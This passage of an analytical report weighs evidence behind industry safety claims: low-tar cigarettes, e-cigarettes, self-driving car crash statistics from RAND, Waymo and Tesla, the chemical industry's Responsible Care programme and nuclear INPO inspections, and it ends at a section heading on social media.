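Independent evidence at first seemed to support low-tar cigarettes. In the late 1960s and 1970s, studies repeatedly found that people who smoked filter or low-tar brands had less lung cancer than other smokers. If the brands were the reason for the difference, lung cancer should have fallen as they took over the market. Instead, the lung cancer death rate among white men rose until 1990, and among women it was still rising when the monograph appeared.

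Two large American Cancer Society studies, which began more than twenty years apart, allowed a more direct comparison. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with much lower machine-measured tar, but their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes they smoked a day and how many years they had smoked.

The monograph suggests two reasons for the conflict. The first is self-selection, since people who choose a "light" brand often worry about their health and may be more likely to quit later. If researchers don't check later whether people still smoke, they can mistake the benefit of quitting for a benefit of the brand. The second is that many studies compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. Suppose a woman switches from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones. These studies would compare her with people who smoke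 25 regular cigarettes, but the question is whether she is better off than when she smoked 20 regular ones.

Some uncertainty remained because lung cancer trends among younger people in Britain suggested that those who had smoked only low-yield cigarettes might fare differently from earlier generations. But the National Cancer Institute insisted that anyone claiming a benefit must prove it, because a false claim may keep people smoking.

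The worst effect of the low-tar brands was probably that they kept people smoking who would otherwise have quit. Companies aimed these brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting. According to HHS, the US health department, millions switched to light cigarettes instead of giving up. If the new cigarettes do harm at the same rate as the old ones, switching saves nobody, and everyone who switches instead of quitting adds the full risk of smoking to the total.

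In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found the major tobacco companies liable for civil racketeering. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* banned them from using "low tar", "light", "mild" and other words suggesting that a cigarette is less hazardous. It also ordered them to tell the public that such cigarettes have no significant health benefit, and that the companies had manipulated the design of cigarettes to ensure the best delivery of nicotine. The companies appealed for years, and the corrective advertisements did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

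### Snuff and e-cigarettes

Some alternatives to cigarettes are less harmful, which makes the number of extra users more important. In 1983 the United States Tobacco Company launched a large campaign for Skoal Bandits, small pouches of moist snuff, with the slogan "Take a pouch instead of a puff". Sales of moist snuff rose by 55 percent between 1978 and 1985, when there were 13 million users, 3 million of them under 21. Kozlowski, in *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* (2018), shows that Congress had evidence that snuff was harmful, but not that it was as harmful as smoking. Congress still required some packages to warn that snuff was "not a safe alternative to cigarettes".

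That warning is true, but many people take it to mean that snuff is no safer than cigarettes, which is false. A smoker who believes this has less reason to switch. But telling teenagers only that snuff is much safer than smoking could encourage those who would otherwise use neither. Those teenagers need to know how using snuff compares with using neither product.

E-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid without burning tobacco, raise the same problem. The best evidence on switching comes from trials that assign smokers at random to e-cigarettes or another method of quitting, which removes the self-selection that biased the low-tar studies. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, covers 80 studies with 29,861 adult smokers in *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, updated in August 2026. Of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to quit, 8 to 10 stop smoking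 for at least six months, compared with 6 who use nicotine replacement such as patches or gum, and 5 who have no help or only counselling.

The reviewers have high confidence in the comparison with nicotine replacement, which rests on 11 studies of 4,114 people. They are less sure about the comparison with no help, because participants knew which treatment they were getting. The nicotine replacement varied from trial to trial. Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, pointed out in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) that the review doesn't show e-cigarettes to be better than a patch combined with a faster-acting product and counselling.

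Even in the favourable result, about 90 of every 100 people were still smoking. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) reported that 54 percent of those who used e-cigarettes to stop smoking were still vaping at six months. Since far fewer had stopped smoking, many of those still vaping were probably also smoking. They may smoke less than before, but the low-tar experience is a good reason to measure what they inhale rather than count their cigarettes.

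These trials measure the benefit to adults who want to quit, but they cannot measure uptake by teenagers who have never smoked, because they enroll only smokers. In the US government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high school students who had vaped in the past 30 days fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 7.8 percent in 2024.

Some of those students would otherwise have smoked, but more than two fifths would not have, by a rough calculation that assumes smoking would not have risen above its 2011 level. Between 2011 and 2019, the share of high school students who smoked cigarettes fell 10 points, from 15.8 to 5.8 percent. Even if e-cigarettes caused this entire drop and every remaining smoker also vaped, that would account for only 15.8 of the 27.5 points. The other 11.7 points represent students who vaped but would not have smoked in 2019.

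The long-term risk of vaping determines how many extra users the benefit to smokers can outweigh. If vaping carries a fifth of the risk of smoking, one smoker who switches offsets four extra users, and if it carries a twentieth, one offsets nineteen. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, senior author of the Cochrane review, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that there is "very strong evidence" that regulated e-cigarettes are substantially less harmful than smoking. But the trials are too short and small to give a lifetime figure. The formula also omits young people who start by vaping and go on to smoke, although the continued decline in youth smoking suggests that this has not been common enough to reverse the trend.

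### A legal standard for the whole population

American law requires regulators to make this kind of calculation. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that sales would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must consider the whole population, weighing the chance that existing tobacco users will stop against the chance that other people will start. A company therefore cannot meet this standard just by showing that its product is less toxic than a cigarette.

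The FDA applied this standard to Juul, the brand most closely associated with the rise in teenage vaping. In June 2022 the agency ordered Juul off the market because of gaps and conflicts in the company's toxicology data, then suspended the order within weeks. In July 2025 it authorised the device with tobacco and menthol refills, after concluding that the benefit to adult smokers who switch outweighed the risks, including those to young people. By then youth vaping had dropped by more than two thirds from its peak. The authorisation does not mean that Juul is safe, and the FDA can withdraw it if the balance of risks and benefits changes.

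The standard still depends on forecasts of who will use a product. But it improves on the rules of the low-tar era because the company must provide evidence about both groups before it sells the product, and the regulator can later check the forecast against national surveys.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

For self-driving cars, the more dangerous product is the human driver. In 2017 RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many people would die if regulators kept these cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

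| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10 percent better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80 percent of US miles | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves ran 500 scenarios through their model. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them, although not always in the first years. In the full report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they found that waiting could match early release only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

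The early cars contribute little to these totals. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 10 percent of all miles and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would save about 370 lives a year. If they covered 80 percent and were 90 percent safer, they would save about 26,600. Almost all the benefit of early release therefore comes from the later period. That benefit depends on the assumptions that use improves the cars and that an early start means most people have one sooner.

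Extra travel can also cancel the benefit of a car that is only 10 percent safer. By the replacement formula, the benefit disappears if the car adds more than about 11 miles for every 100 miles of human driving it replaces (1/0.9 − 1 = 0.11). People who can work or sleep in the car might well travel that much more. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) leave the effect on travel for the user to choose. They also state that the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. It calculates the results of a set of assumptions, so agreement among 500 scenarios is convincing only if they cover a wide enough range of assumptions.

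Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and said neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

Kalra herself did not recommend releasing the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right point was probably somewhere in between. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, faced a similar backlash. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. But Waymo, its main competitor, kept operating, so the backlash did not halt the whole industry.

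### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city. Its June 2026 safety update covers 220.6 million miles driven without a human through March 2026 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows of counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

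| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 50 | about 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 371 | about 66 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 863 | about 156 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 56 | 9 | 84% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 38 | 6 | 84% |

Luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even though three serious crashes is a small number. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 serious crashes would be 82 percent fewer than 50. The figures also cover external harm, since they include injuries to anyone in the crash, regardless of fault. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, 73 of which caused injuries, compared with an expected 139.

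The human benchmark is the hardest part of the comparison. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched Waymo's crashes with police records for the same types of vehicle, road and location. Waymo then gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of them to the police. It doesn't make this correction for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes Waymo's advantage in those categories look smaller than it is.

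The benchmark has gaps as well. It leaves out freeways and cannot adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it shows how Waymo compares with present traffic. A test against the best alternative would also need to compare Waymo with a sober driver in a new car that brakes automatically. Waymo does not operate where there is much snow, so its record cannot support a claim about winter roads.

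Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published lists that let others repeat the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, separately analyzed an earlier period. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Because companies report scrapes that a private driver would ignore, IIHS researchers judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. It had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

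The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different events over different periods, and Waymo's weighting raises the human crash rate in busy districts. In Austin, IIHS found 4 percent more crashes than with human drivers, but the sample was small. Overall, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is convincing, but any one percentage depends heavily on the method.

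Waymo's record also casts doubt on one of RAND's assumptions. Its 220.6 million miles are less than a hundredth of one percent of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year. The company achieved large reductions in injuries with a few city fleets, not with millions of privately owned cars. Public use may well have helped it improve, but evidently that use did not have to be widespread. RAND, though, was considering consumer cars that could drive anywhere, which is a harder problem than a taxi service in chosen cities.

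### Tesla's comparison

Tesla makes a similar claim about different technology. Its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) systems steer and brake, but the owner has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In its safety report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla counted one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, and gave a US average of one for every 702,000 miles. These figures make Autopilot look about nine times as safe as average US driving.

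But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have no crossings or pedestrians and far fewer crashes per mile. Suppose all cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, and that Autopilot doesn't change either rate. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles are on highways, its overall rate is 0.65. If 30 percent of all driving is on highways, the general rate is 1.55. Autopilot's rate is then 58 percent lower than the general rate, entirely because of where drivers use it.

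Crash rates vary by location even when highways are excluded. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 2.03 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco. The company therefore advises against comparing its cars with a national average. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and their owners differ from the average driver. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot removes some of these differences, but not the difference in roads.

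Even perfectly adjusted figures would measure the software and driver together, because a crash that the driver prevents by taking the wheel doesn't appear in them. That is a fair way to assess a supervised system, but it cannot show how the car would perform alone. Supervision also has its own risks. IIHS notes that monitoring such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Tesla's figures may be consistent with a safety benefit, but they can't show whether it exists or how large it is.

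Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most other companies, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS could analyse Waymo because Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage. IIHS found that Waymo's competitors do not.

### Faults, deaths and added travel

Good average crash statistics can hide a dangerous fault. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The company changed its software, but the Austin school district reported further violations, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for another update. These violations would not appear in crash statistics unless a car hit somebody. Wider use did reveal the fault, and one update can reach every car, but the first update did not fix the problem.

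NHTSA has also acted on Tesla. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In October 2025 the agency began investigating nearly 2.9 million cars after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

Deaths are much harder to assess than injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have about 2.6 deaths in the 220.6 million miles Waymo has driven. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths would show an improvement only if human drivers would be expected to have at least three over the same distance. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer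 deaths, but Waymo's headline figures combine the two, so they don't show whether deaths alone are lower.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out added travel, because the company assumes that human drivers would have covered the same distance. At the current rates of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.91 for human drivers, Waymo would increase the number of these crashes only if more than 82 percent of its miles were additional. This margin is smaller if passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which is much safer per passenger than a car. Each of those trips also puts another car on the street.

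## Industry self-governance: Responsible Care and nuclear power

Researchers can test a self-governance claim by comparing companies that follow the rules with similar companies that do not. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, suits this test unusually well because only some American chemical companies joined it, and federal law made both members and non-members report their toxic emissions. The programme probably reduced members' accidents, but it does not seem to have reduced their pollution. The nuclear industry built a programme with much stronger enforcement. It probably improved safety too, although nobody has been able to measure by how much.

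### Why chemical companies wrote their own rules

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed at least 3,000 people. The disaster hurt every chemical company's reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled learning from Bhopal that a company could have the best performance in the world and still suffer when another had an accident.

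Each chemical company benefited when the others ran safer plants, but would have preferred to leave the expense to them. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), tried to solve this problem by making Responsible Care a condition of membership from late 1989.

Members had to accept ten guiding principles, such as giving priority to health, safety and the environment when planning new products. They also had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, transport, and customers' safe use of chemicals.

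These were standards for procedures, not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

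Such a programme could still work. Executives might embarrass a badly run company at industry meetings, engineers might share methods, and managers might come to see pollution as their responsibility. But a badly run company could also join to improve its reputation and change very little. Outsiders would then find it harder to identify, because it had made the same public commitment as the other members.

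### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox used the government's Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals that require an emergency report after a smaller spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

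Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not when King and Lenox used *fixed effects*, which compare each company or plant with itself over time, to correct for self-selection.

That second result is less reassuring about the programme than it sounds. At the company level, the estimated disadvantage of membership grew from 0.045 to 0.070 on the researchers' scale, and its standard error nearly tripled. At the plant level, the estimate shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. A fixed-effects comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

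The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the pace of improvement increased among companies outside Responsible Care and hardly changed among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit.

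Self-selection could have biased these results in either direction. Companies that struggle to reduce pollution may join to get help or deflect criticism, which makes the programme look ineffective, while companies that already plan to reduce it may join to get credit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with *instrumental variables*, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied.

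*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, explains the idea with an example. Suppose regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow must spend the money anyway, joining Responsible Care now costs less, and if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly clean up the Louisiana plant, so if plants whose owners face such pressure elsewhere pollute less, membership is the likely reason. This method cannot work for a company with only one plant, so the economists also used other instruments, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

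The published study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the scale of operations, was 15.1 percent higher.

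The working paper, which covered 2,735 plants, gave smaller figures. It found no average reduction in pollution intensity, and only some versions of the analysis showed an increase in air pollution intensity, of 7 to 9 percent. The raw data could be misleading. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution intensity fell by 11.8 percent a year among members and only 2.6 percent among non-members, and a trade association could truthfully have advertised those figures. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty plants tend to improve faster in any case, perhaps because they have not yet made the cheap and easy changes.

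The instruments could give misleading results if what a company does in one state directly affects its pollution in another. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana, the method would attribute the improvement to Responsible Care, so this error cannot explain why the programme looks harmful. But if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would attribute the increase in pollution there to the programme. The studies therefore give good evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce members' pollution, and weaker evidence that the programme increased it.

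### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They again used regulatory pressure over pollution as their instrument, since it should make a company more likely to join without directly affecting accidents at its plants. They estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. This implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme and 1.3 with it.

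They also used *propensity score matching*, which compares members with non-members that seemed equally likely to join based on their measured characteristics. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent if the rate without the programme was again 4.3. Even so, they estimated the savings at $180 million a year.

Matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences between companies. If accident-prone companies were more likely to join, for example, matching would understate the benefit. The instrument can correct for such differences, but only if pollution rules affect accidents solely through membership. Equipment that companies install to control emissions may also prevent leaks and fires, and the estimated effect of Responsible Care would then include that improvement.

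The exact size of the effect is doubtful for another reason. The economists estimated that membership prevented 5.75 accidents a year per 100 plants among the kinds the codes most directly address, but only 2.99 among accidents of all kinds. Both figures could be true of the same plants only if other accidents became more common. Membership probably did reduce accidents, since both methods suggest a reduction, but any mention of the 69 percent figure should include the much smaller estimate from matching.

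### Who pays for an accident

The most likely explanation for the different results is that accidents harm the company itself, while pollution mostly harms other people. An explosion can kill employees, destroy equipment and stop production. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an average accident, with three or four injured workers, reduced the company's share price by about 1.4 percent within five days. If a worker died, the shares lost a further 2.6 percent. A company that learns at an industry meeting how to prevent explosions therefore has good reason to use the advice, even if nobody checks. Following advice on reducing legal emissions may cost it money and mainly benefit the people who live downwind.

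This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and none of these studies tested it directly. Companies estimate and report their own emissions, and King and Lenox suggest that members may have reported theirs more fully, which would make them look dirtier than non-members. Accidents such as explosions are harder to leave unreported. Members may also have put most of their effort into preventing accidents because the programme began after one. Accidents can also cause enormous external harm, as Bhopal did.

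To test whether cost to the company explains which emissions Responsible Care members reduced, researchers could compare emissions that waste expensive materials with those that cost the company nothing. If the explanation is right, members should have reduced the first kind more. The history of leaded gasoline also fits, since its makers quickly made their factories safer after workers died but did far less about slow harm to the public.

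### Outside certification

If Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution because nobody checked its members, outside inspection should have helped, as King and Lenox hoped it would. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain third-party certification, which allowed researchers to test whether inspection helped.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants. They subtracted the change in accidents at non-members' plants from the change at members' plants, to cancel out industry-wide trends,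 and also found no significant effect.

The result for accidents does not rule out a modest benefit. The study had 10,315 observations, each covering one plant for one year. If about 4 percent of them included an accident, as in the earlier research, there would be roughly 400 accidents, split between members and non-members and between the periods before and after 2005. That is probably enough to detect a 50 percent fall in accidents but not a 15 percent fall.

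Certification may have done little because auditors checked plants' procedures rather than their results. Independent auditing can make a standard more credible, but if the standard sets no target for reducing waste, an auditor can honestly approve a plant that has a waste-reduction procedure even though its waste is not falling.

### Reputation and inspections

Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how they affected the share prices of other companies operating in the same line of business. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company reduced the others' share prices by about 0.3 percent. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1 percent, and once Responsible Care began it was negligible. They found no good evidence that the loss shrank simply because investors had stopped thinking about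 Bhopal as the years passed.

The improvement came because accidents at members' plants now did less damage to the rest of the industry. Non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King think better communication reduced the damage. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association helped companies respond quickly after an accident. If members were having fewer accidents, investors may also have been right to worry less. But the programme's reputation is not evidence that it reduced pollution.

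Membership may also have reduced official scrutiny. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. They focused on planned inspections, which do not depend on a plant's current performance, unlike those triggered by an accident or complaint. Members had fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, although they were no less likely to be inspected overall. This could be a sensible use of inspectors' time if members were safer, but it also means that a voluntary programme can replace some outside checks without any change in the law.

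### The industry's recent figures

The trade association now publishes far more data than it did in the 1990s. American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) gives these changes among members since 2017:

| Measure | Change since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Most serious class of process safety events | −24% |
| Employee injury and illness rate | −26% |
| Contractor injury and illness rate | −11% |
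| Incidents during distribution | −26% |

These improvements may well be real, but without a comparison the figures do not show that Responsible Care caused them. Non-members also have access to better equipment and must follow the same federal rules.

In its one comparison with outsiders, the American Chemistry Council describes its members as five times safer than manufacturing overall and three times safer than the whole chemical business (*Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate*, 2026). But a large automated plant may have few injuries whether or not it belongs to a programme. The comparison also concerns employees, so it can miss injuries to contractors, whose injury rate has fallen less than half as much as that of employees.

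Progress has not been steady on every measure. The previous year's edition, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers 2025* (2025), reported a 35 percent fall in distribution incidents. If the two editions used the same baseline, these incidents rose by about 14 percent in a year, though the new edition still reported a large reduction since 2017.

The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) mostly reports pollution per unit of output. Greenhouse gas intensity, for instance, fell by 14 percent, but total emissions would still rise if output grew by more than about 16 percent. The exception is hazardous air pollutants, for which total emissions fell by 6 percent. A year earlier, the council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) had shown total emissions of these pollutants 2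 percent higher than in 2017. The council explained that 14 percent more plants were reporting them, and emissions per reporting plant had indeed fallen by about 10 percent. This is a reasonable defence if the additional plants already existed and had only just begun to report, but if they were new or expanded, people nearby were breathing additional pollution.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

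In March 1979, five years before Bhopal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but nuclear operators realised that an accident at any plant could threaten all of them. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which, unlike the chemical association, sends inspectors.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in its 2011 report as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from nuclear companies, but never from the company under inspection. Each team spent two weeks at the site and watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire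 people who knew as much as those they inspected.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operating companies and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. About 40 percent of sites earned a 1, and INPO recognized these sites at a dinner afterwards. The executives could also lend staff to a struggling plant, and had good reason to, because its failure could close their own plants.

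Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, also charged lower premiums to sites with better INPO grades, and required companies to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight. Insurance does not always make companies more careful, because a company that can pass on its losses has less reason to avoid them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers are most likely to reduce harm when they cover catastrophic accidents and inspect their customers, and favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. The nuclear insurer fits Trout's description well. It covers damage to the plant, not to neighbours, but an accident bad enough to harm neighbours would probably also ruin the reactor. The owner's interests are therefore closer to the public's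 than a chemical company's are in the case of routine emissions.

INPO also avoids a conflict of interest that weakened self-governance in the oil industry. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards and also lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the National Commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The government relied on those standards when it wrote its own rules. INPO does no lobbying or public promotion of nuclear power, according to its chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

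INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to shut down. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules, it must make sure that the NRC is told. INPO's own strongest sanction is to suspend a member, which could also threaten the member's insurance. King and Lenox describe the NRC's role with a phrase from the political scientist Joseph Rees, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that cooperation was also easier in nuclear power because it had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between them.

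### Peach Bottom

In one case, peer pressure plainly failed without the regulator. Austin (1988), writing for the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent the NRC a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, about the history of the company's Peach Bottom plant. INPO inspectors had found clear signs of decline there in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, and Pate told the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". He found the company's managers defensive. INPO checked progress in April 1986 and raised the grade slightly, to 4, in October.

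On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. The order came 27 months after INPO's first warning and 15 months after INPO gave the plant its lowest grade. The National Commission describes that grade as one that triggers a shutdown, but it did not trigger one at Peach Bottom. Witnesses in the company's own investigation later alleged that almost every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the months before the order. They also described video games and rubber band fights in the control room.

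To its credit, INPO had recognised a badly run plant early. But managers willing to ignore its criticism could keep the reactor running. Even after the shutdown, the company at first refused to show INPO the evidence from its investigation. Pate bypassed the managers and went to the board of directors, and in 1988 INPO helped bring about the removal of the company's leaders. The NRC had not acted quickly either, though it too had criticised the plant in 1986 and had met the chief executive privately that November.

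### Whether INPO made nuclear plants safer

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since 1979. INPO reports that its members' collective radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near their lowest ever. The median plant can now produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output over time, though this measures reliability more than safety. However, emergency reactor shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO calls its goal of halving the number of serious events from the 2021 level "challenging".

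*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's detailed study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, makes the main scholarly case that INPO contributed to the earlier improvement. Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a success. A case study like this can show how inspectors and executives put pressure on a weak plant, but it is hard to tell from one what would have happened without INPO.

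Statistical studies like those of Responsible Care are not possible here because every American company that operates a nuclear plant has belonged to INPO from the start, leaving no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its own oversight at the same time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes the improvement partly to its own changes after Three Mile Island, such as stationing at least two inspectors at each site and requiring companies to report serious events immediately. According to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, the industry's lobby group credits both the regulator and INPO, along with rules that concentrate on the largest risks. PNNL, a US government laboratory, describes the success of the industry's improvement programme in the 1980s as "partly due" to INPO.

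That modest wording is about right. INPO very likely had some effect, because it had expert inspectors, a way to make chief executives care about their findings, and a regulator that could act when the executives did not. But the evidence is not enough to separate INPO's contribution from the regulator's, and there is no evidence that INPO could have done the job alone. The National Commission concluded that industry self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. It cited the Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2004 let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008.

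If researchers had INPO's grades, they could check whether plants with poor grades later had more serious events, and whether those plants improved faster than others that had narrowly earned a better grade. INPO keeps the grades confidential because it believes that plant staff would otherwise be less frank with its inspectors. Confidentiality may well make the inspections better, but it also prevents the public from finding out how well they work.

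## Social media: connection, safety tools and company-held evidence

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, made an adoption claim in 2017 when he argued that connecting more people would help keep them safe. His company, now called Meta, argues today that its own rules and tools protect teenagers, which is a self-governance claim. Outside economists have found that wider use of Facebook probably made its users' mental health slightly worse on average. The claim about teenagers is harder to check because Meta holds most of the evidence, much as INPO holds its grades, and the public has seen it mainly through leaks and lawsuits.

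### What Facebook and Meta claimed

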